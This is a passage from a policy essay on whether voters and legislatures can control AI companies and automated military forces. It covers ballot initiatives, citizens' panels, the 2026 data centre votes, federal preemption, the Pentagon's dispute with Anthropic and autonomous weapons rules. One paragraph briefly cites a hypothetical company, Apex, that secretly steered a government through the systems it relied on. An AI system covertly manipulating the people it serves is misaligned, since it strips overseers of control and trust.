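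Heavy spending does not always win an initiative campaign. In 2022 online betting companies spent about $170 million on Proposition 27, which would have legalised their business in California, and lost by 82% to 18%. Their opponents, mostly Native American tribes with casinos, were also rich. The political scientist Elisabeth Gerber found in *The Populist Paradox* (1999) that business groups were much better at defeating initiatives than at passing their own. This would not help citizens who want to restrict an AI company, because the company would be trying to defeat their initiative, which is where spending helps most.

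Under Swiss rules, the companies behind Proposition 22 could not have bought television advertisements, and the legislature could have put a compromise beside their proposal on the ballot, with a run-off question in case both passed. California could let its legislature do this, but it could not ban the advertisements, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that states may not stop companies from spending money on ballot campaigns.

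California has one useful substitute for a counter-proposal, because sponsors can withdraw an initiative before it qualifies for the ballot. In 2018 the property developer Alastair Mactaggart had enough signatures for a measure on data privacy, and the legislature passed a privacy law on the last day he could withdraw the measure. The law gave Californians the right to see the personal data companies held about them. The threat of an initiative can therefore work against large technology companies in a state of almost 40 million people, though this one needed a sponsor rich enough to pay for the signatures.

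### Citizens chosen by lot

If millions of people cannot deliberate together, a small number chosen by lot might do it for them. The accuracy of a random sample depends on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the population, so statistically this works well at any scale. If 55% of a country favours a proposal, a random panel of 100 will fail to produce a majority for it about 18% of the time, and a panel of 1,000 less than 0.1% of the time, whether the country has 5 million people or 500 million.

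Real panels are less representative, since many people decline the invitation. Members are also meant to change their minds as they learn, so after several weekends of evidence they may no longer agree with the public. Ireland has seen both outcomes. An assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. In March 2024, 68% of voters rejected a constitutional amendment on family and 74% rejected one on care. Both amendments followed a citizens' assembly, although the government had changed the assembly's wording.

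Critics usually object that such panels do not take power from those who already hold it. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron set up a French convention of 150 citizens on climate policy and promised to pass on its proposals "without filter". The convention made 149 proposals, but Macron rejected some immediately and the government weakened others. The members later met again and gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10.

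*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for measuring how much power a panel or other democratic process really has over an AI company or a government.

| Level | What the process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, as the company or government decides alone |
| 1 | Gives advice when the company or government asks for it |
| 2 | Makes a decision that takes effect unless the company or government vetoes or amends it by a procedure fixed in advance |
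| 3 | Makes a binding decision |
| 4 | Makes binding decisions that certain events set in motion automatically, such as the planned release of a new model |
| 5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place |

On this scale, the French convention was promised roughly level 2 but got level 1. Ovadya and colleagues don't think a higher level is always better, because a binding decision by poorly informed or unrepresentative people could do harm. Before moving a process to a higher level, they would check whether it is good enough, including whether it can withstand manipulation.

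Even the highest level does not settle who would make a company obey. A firm could promise to follow a panel's decisions and then change its mind when they became expensive. Ovadya and colleagues recognise that an organisation must be able to bind itself legally or technically. The compliance condition applies again to a government with automated forces, because a panel of 100 people cannot withhold anything that such a government needs.

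Panels are also easy to corrupt once their members are known. A company that would have to persuade half a million voters in a referendum would need to win over only 51 members of a panel of 100. Short terms and secret membership would make this harder, as they do for juries. Letting a panel inform a vote is safer than letting it replace one, because bribing the panel would not decide the result. In Oregon, panels of about 20 citizens have studied ballot measures for several days and written a page of findings for the official voters' pamphlet, so every voter can benefit from a discussion that only a few had time to hold.

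### Deliberation with the help of AI

AI might let far more people take part. *LLMs may enable direct democracy at scale*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that citizens describe their concerns in their own words and that language models combine millions of these statements into one document. The post estimates that summarising 100 opinions might take people five hours of work and a model a few minutes.

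Language models could at least read every voter's views cheaply. If each of 240 million American voters wrote 150 words, a model would have to process about 48 billion tokens, which would cost $48,000 at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens. A person listening to each voter for one minute would need 457 years without breaks.

Commenters on the post reasonably objected that a small mistake in how the system weighs opinions could have large effects, and that people are much better at reporting that something hurts than at choosing a remedy. One pointed out that choosing legislators by lot would be far simpler. The author agreed that people's complaints were more useful than their solutions, and suggested giving everyone's statement the same limited influence so that people would concentrate on what affected them.

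A more basic difficulty is that a summary can't be checked by repeating it, as a vote count can. Two models could summarise the same 240 million statements differently, even if neither was designed to favour a side. Whoever chose the model and wrote its instructions would have much of the power of an agenda setter, and could use it without leaving obvious evidence. It would help to publish the statements, let several groups summarise them, and give voters the final decision on any resulting proposal.

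Experiments so far have been much smaller. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind recruited 5,734 people in Britain. Small groups wrote down their views on a political question, and a model drafted a statement for the group, then revised it after members criticised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The result is useful but modest, and the study did not test whether anyone would act on the statements.

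Anthropic's trial in 2023 came closer to a real decision. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for an AI model, submitting 1,127 statements and casting more than 38,000 votes. The company trained a research model on the results, but according to Ovadya and colleagues, it used only one of the principles to train a model it released. The company chose the question and decided what to do with the answers, so the trial was level 1 on their scale.

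In 2024 Taiwan's government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, and about 450 respondents discussed online fraud in small video groups. AI helped run and summarise the meetings. That summer, parliament passed a law making platforms verify who pays for advertisements. The case is good evidence that such a process can produce workable rules quickly. But the government already wanted to act against the fraud, so the case does little to show that the process can constrain a government that objects to the rules.

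### No worldwide electorate

Ovadya and colleagues argue that panels chosen by lot could work even globally, and there have been attempts. In 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook, held a forum in which about 6,000 people from 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual worlds. In 2021 a group of researchers and activists organised a Global Assembly of 100 people before the UN climate conference. Because no list of the world's population exists, they picked 100 random points on a map, weighted by population, and asked local organisations to find participants near each one. The assembly produced a declaration, which the governments at the conference had no obligation to answer.

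A worldwide referendum would be much harder to hold. It would need an electoral register, a secret ballot and a free campaign in every country, including the autocracies, which outnumber democracies. A ruler who can falsify a national result could just as easily falsify his country's votes in a global referendum. Countries would also disagree about how to add up the votes. India and China have more than a third of the world's people, so small states would probably demand approval by a majority of countries as well, similar to the Swiss majority of cantons, and large states would resist it.

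The nearest existing institution is the European Citizens' Initiative, which covers 27 democracies that already share courts and a parliament. A million signatures, with a minimum number in at least seven countries, oblige the European Commission to consider a proposal and explain its response, but the Commission can decline to act. Since citizens of the European Union cannot force a binding vote even on their common laws, a worldwide equivalent is unlikely soon.

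National votes remain possible, but their effects mostly stop at the border. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against starting up a completed nuclear power station, which has never operated. Czechoslovakia later began building another, Temelín, about 60 kilometres from the Austrian border, and Austrian voters had no say in it. If a country banned the development of certain AI systems, its citizens could still end up using, or facing, the same systems from abroad.

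Voters in two rival countries might all prefer that neither build an automated army, yet reject a ban because they expect the other country to build one anyway. One solution would be a conditional referendum, in which the ban takes effect only when the rival adopts an equivalent one. Some American states have a similar agreement to back the winner of the national popular vote in presidential elections, which applies only once states with a majority of the electoral votes have joined. An agreement between rival countries on automated armies would also need inspections, because software is much easier to hide than a missile. If one of the countries is a dictatorship, its people may never get to vote on a ban.

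Voters can restrict what their government may do to its own citizens without waiting for other countries to do the same. A country that forbids its automated forces to operate at home, or requires a court's approval first, can keep every weapon it would use against a foreign army, so a rival that refuses to adopt the same rule gains little advantage in war.

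## Whether voters can reach the companies and armed forces that run automated systems

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, which house the computers that run AI. They favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Americans have had no direct vote on military AI, which depends on Congress, the president and the companies that supply the armed forces.

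### What the data centre measures did

About half the measures were in Ohio, which has more than 250 data centres. Counts of the total vary. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) put the number of restrictions at 44. Most counts include only one defeat, in Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected an amendment that would have required public hearings before officials approved very large industrial projects.

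Some restrictions were much stricter than others. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counts at least six outright bans, although its headline suggests ten. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* describes several other kinds of restrictions.

| Restriction | Example |
|---|---|
| Cap on electricity use | Typically 25 megawatts |
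| Temporary halt | 180 days in some places |
| Public approval | Officials must obtain it before a project goes ahead |
| Outright ban | Urbana and Hubbard, Ohio, with 76% and 77% in favour |
| Long ban that officials cannot lift | Ten years in one Kansas measure, for centres using over 100,000 gallons of water a day, unless voters agree to end it |

More than half the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group has an interest in a high figure, and companies can reach that ratio without spending much if the local campaigns are very small. But if the estimate is roughly right, these votes are an exception to Elisabeth Gerber's finding that business groups are good at defeating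 initiatives.

The subject of the measure probably helped, because people could picture the building near their homes and expected it to raise their electricity bills. A measure on who may alter an army's software would not have angry local residents campaigning for it.

Disputes over data centres also led voters to recall the mayor and two council members in Piqua, Ohio, and the mayor of Yukon, Oklahoma, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*.

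### Whether a town can stop a company

In the earlier example of 20 commanders, one refusal was enough to stop an order, but a company looking for a building site needs only one town to accept. Suppose 50 towns have suitable land and each has a 90% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.9^50, or more than 99%. If the company needs ten sites, however, its chance of finding them is between 2% and 3%. Local vetoes can therefore do little to stop a single project, but they could seriously hinder an industry that wants to build in many places at once.

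Local bans have so far slowed very little construction. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 300 bans had delayed only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, while the industry expected to bring 38 gigawatts into service by 2027. The delayed projects may still go ahead. It is too early to know how many projects companies will cancel or move because of the November votes.

The effect is small partly because state law often protects projects that already have approval. Companies can also adapt. OpenAI and Anthropic were already looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts, some of which would fit under a 25-megawatt cap. In principle, a company that wanted a gigawatt could build 40 centres of 25 megawatts each, though this would probably cost more than one large site.

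According to National Law Review, limits on new data centres are likely to make existing ones more valuable, because their owners will face less competition and may be able to charge higher rents. A vote to limit construction could therefore enrich the companies that already own data centres.

Even a fully effective veto would decide only where a company can build. The measures dealt mainly with electricity, water, noise and land, and did not address whom the AI running in a data centre should obey. A town could win every concession it asked for and still gain no influence over how a model behaves.

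### Federal attempts to override state laws

States have made most American rules about AI itself. The Trump administration has tried to override many of them, but Congress has been unwilling to help. The Senate rejected a broad override of state AI laws by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Supporters also failed to attach an override to the defence policy act for 2026.

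President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. The order also called for a federal law that would override state AI rules, except those on child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI, according to Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026).

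A president cannot cancel a state law by order, but a lawsuit can put pressure on a state before any court rules. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and the state replaced the law in May 2026. EPIC, a privacy group, complained that the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Colorado may have had other reasons to rewrite the law. Still, the case resembles those of the Swiss cantons where governments gave way before citizens had forced a vote, but here the pressure came from a company and the federal government.

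An act of Congress would threaten direct democracy more, because it could override state laws passed by either legislators or voters. Missouri's new protection for initiatives would not prevent this, because it binds only the state's own legislators.

In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, but still let them regulate how people use it. In return, the largest developers would have to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors to check their compliance every six months (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a three-year freeze, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption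 as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

The democratic case for national rules is that a California law can change products used by people in Ohio, who cannot vote out California's legislators. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, adds that conflicting state laws are particularly expensive for small businesses. These are much stronger reasons for Congress to set a national standard than for it to block state laws without setting one. By November, Trahan was rewriting a later version of the bill so that federal rules would be a minimum and stricter state laws would remain in force.

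### What the midterm elections changed

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and will have a 56–44 majority in the Senate. From January 2027 they will control which AI bills come to a vote and can order company executives to testify. They will still need Republican votes to reach the 60 that most Senate bills require, and they are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto.

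In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The poll does not show how many voted differently because of the issue, but candidates clearly thought it was worth campaigning on. Sherrod Brown made opposition to data centres central to his Ohio Senate campaign and beat the Republican incumbent by about five points. Musk spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and candidates who supported AI, but Republicans still lost their majorities.

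Investigations may be the new majority's quickest tool, since they do not need the president's signature. The White House has prepared for them with a new executive order that tells federal contractors to notify it when Congress asks about their work, according to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*. Contractors can still answer, but the administration will learn early what legislators are looking for.

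### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Neither a town's vote nor a state law can control how the US armed forces use AI. In early 2026, two of the clearest limits on that use came from a supplier's contract terms.

In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except two, which barred the use of its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. These weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said such weapons might prove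 critical to national defence but that current AI was too unreliable to power them.

On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In early March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, which gave itself 180 days to remove the model from its systems. Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains how the courts reached opposite results.

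| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk under the law | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Result | Struck down the designation | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |
| Main reasoning | Enforcing contract terms in good faith is not sabotage by an adversary | Training Claude to refuse certain tasks is a way of manipulating it, whatever the motive |

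Much of the conflict comes from the wording of the two laws, but the courts also disagreed about the government's conduct. The California judge found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech, while the appeals court rejected the retaliation claim, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider. On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

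Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the appeals court majority's view that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic would stop Claude from performing functions "that the Department deems contractually authorized and necessary". By similar reasoning, a company that trained a model to refuse unlawful orders might be labeled a supply-chain risk whenever the Pentagon considered the orders lawful. Congress could greatly reduce this danger by passing a law that requires models to refuse unlawful orders.

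### Elected commanders and private refusals

The Pentagon has a good democratic argument against letting a supplier decide which lawful missions its products support. Voters elect the president and the Congress that funds the armed forces and can restrict them, but they did not elect Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A supplier with that power would have a veto over defence policy that no election could remove. A company with different opinions from Anthropic's might refuse to help defend an ally, and soldiers who relied on its software would have to replace it during a war.

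Anthropic's defenders can reply that "lawful" includes everything Congress has not yet forbidden. Officials who want to use a system in a new way are usually the first to judge whether that is legal, and a secret programme may never come before a court. The South Korean colonel who held up the helicopters in 2024 was also unelected, but his refusal gave elected legislators more time to reach the Assembly and vote.

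Whether a company refuses openly also matters. Anthropic stated its limits, so the Pentagon could dispute them or choose another supplier. Hadshar's imaginary company Apex secretly steered the government that relied on it, which would be far more dangerous. A legislature could allow suppliers to refuse work on published terms but make it a crime to build hidden restrictions into their systems.

A company's open refusal is a weak check when the government has other suppliers. Buying from several companies protects a government against one that is disloyal, but it also lets the government get around one that objects. By refusing, Anthropic could keep the Pentagon from using Anthropic's model, but not from using other companies' AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

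It may have had more effect as a warning. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, senators' sudden interest in the subject reflected unease about the administration's changes to military AI policy. They introduced several bills within a few weeks.

### What Congress has made law

American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The main rule is the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can satisfy the directive by assessing an area and deciding to send in a weapon that then selects its own targets, without anyone approving each one.

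Congress has mostly asked for information. The Pentagon must tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days if it changes the directive, and must report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The defence act for 2026 added a framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, according to LawAI. As of April, however, Congress had not passed a law on how the Pentagon could use those models or how reliable they had to be. In June Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. Congress must be told about the changes but would have to pass a law to stop them.

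The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of such a law that month, as part of the defence bill for 2027. The draft would require that human operators be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and that the weapons keep records of how they selected targets. It would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the bill would ban using AI to monitor or target individuals in the United States, though Liang notes that rival proposals had more specific protections against surveillance.

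The wording may leave the executive considerable freedom. The draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which critics have long found vague. A separate bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin would let the defence secretary waive its limits in "extraordinary circumstances", according to Responsible Statecraft. A president who wanted to misuse the weapons would probably claim that such circumstances existed.

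The House passed its own defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, with weaker rules on autonomous weapons. The Senate did not have enough votes to begin debating its version. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), both bills expire if the chambers do not agree on a final text by 3 January 2027, and the new Congress has to start again. The rules have stalled despite public support. In a poll by ARI, a group that advocates safeguards on AI, 75% of Americans agreed that decisions to use lethal force in war should involve meaningful human judgment.

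Congress has more control over money. The Pentagon wanted to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to $55 billion in one year, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. The administration hoped to fund $53.6 billion of drone production through a special budget bill, but by December that bill seemed unlikely to pass. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that senators offered the group an extra $3 billion in the ordinary spending bill.

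Romer and Rosenthal's model helps explain the difference. If Congress cannot agree on spending, the usual fallback is a temporary law that continues last year's budget and stops most new programmes from starting, so the president has to win votes to get more drones. If Congress cannot agree on rules for using the drones, the fallback is whatever the Pentagon's own directive allows, so the president remains free to decide how to use the ones he has.

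### How far automation had gone in Iran

The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 gives some idea of how much military work AI already does. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. A single team reviewing them all would have had about 86 seconds per target, hardly enough to check any of them, while twenty teams working around the clock would have had about 29 minutes for each.

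One strike during the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to press reports citing American officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Until the findings are public, voters cannot judge whether the people who approved the strike had enough time and information to refuse it.

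Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, although Trump had ordered agencies the day before the war began to stop using Anthropic's technology. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one. A supplier can hardly enforce limits on a customer's use of its model without knowing how the customer uses it.

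Maven helps people find and choose targets, and people still approve the strikes, so it is far from an army that needs no soldiers. As of April, the Congressional Research Service had found no public evidence that the Pentagon was using Claude or a similar model inside an autonomous weapon. But a system like Maven can reduce the number of people who examine a target closely and leave the rest less time to object, which makes refusal less likely even though nobody has lost the right to refuse.

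The Pentagon wants to open an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The president can create the command under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026). But the Senate would have to approve its four-star commander, and the command may need new laws to get the budget and purchasing powers the Pentagon wants for it. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that those laws will not be easy to pass.

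### Who controls the companies

Amodei has publicly agreed that nobody elected the people who run AI companies. Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public would do little to change this. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the company's board. On almost all other matters, a single share that the seven co-founders hold through a company carries 50.1% of the vote.

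The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and can do so without losing their voting majority. Their control ends only when fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. This would make it hard to give citizens influence through a public wealth fund. A fund that bought every other voting share would receive large dividends but still lose every ordinary vote by 50.1% to 49.9%.

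The structure is defensible because founders whom nobody can outvote can refuse the Pentagon's terms, even when ordinary shareholders might press the company to accept them and keep the contract. But the founders can also change their minds, and someone who welcomed Anthropic's two limits in 2026 has no way to ensure that the company keeps them.

Americans can vote a president out, and Congress can impeach one. Voters cannot remove the founders of an AI company, so they have to rely on the law to restrict what the company does. ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that if Congress does not act, contractors, technology companies and executive officials will set the rules for autonomous weapons.

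### How long each decision takes

Governments can deploy or withdraw an automated system much faster than voters, legislators or courts can usually respond.

| Action | Time |
|---|---|
| Legal review of an anti-drone weapon under a new Pentagon policy | Generally 10 days |
| The Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude | 180 days |
| Anthropic's challenge in the appeals court, from filing to ruling | 200 days |
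| US defence bill for 2027, from House committee approval to expiry | 7 months, with no law if negotiations fail |
| Swiss referendum on arms exports, from the law's passage to the vote | 11 months |
| Autonomous Warfare Command, from the founding memo to the planned opening | 12 months |
| Swiss citizens' initiative | Up to 18 months for signatures, then often years before the vote |
| International rules on autonomous weapons, from the Geneva talks of November 2026 | 2 years, and the rules may not be binding |

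The appeals court took longer to rule on the designation than the Pentagon had allowed for removing Claude, so a ruling for Anthropic would have come after much of the damage to its military business. Courts can act faster by suspending a measure while they consider it, but the appeals court refused to do so in April.

The policy on anti-drone weapons also makes it harder for officials to delay. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* describes a memo that requires officials to treat delay as an operational risk and to give written reasons for any refusal. The memo does not permit anyone to break the law, and there are good reasons to approve anti-drone defences quickly. But if such rules were applied more widely, they would discourage the slow, unexplained reluctance that helped defeat martial law in South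 Korea.

Because a law that regulates one model may be obsolete before it takes effect, legislators could write rules that apply to any model, such as rules on who may order an automated force to operate inside the country. Legislators could also change the default so that the government needs approval before it deploys a new kind of automated weapon. The Kansas measure already does something similar by barring companies from building large data centres for ten years unless voters agree to lift the ban.

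The Pentagon would object that it cannot wait for approval during an attack. Emil Michael, who heads its research and engineering, has described an interceptor that might have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of launch. Congress could approve that system in advance and let it fire without further approval. Congress could still require approval for automated forces that police streets, guard polling stations or break strikes, since waiting for a vote in those cases would seldom cause the government to lose a war.
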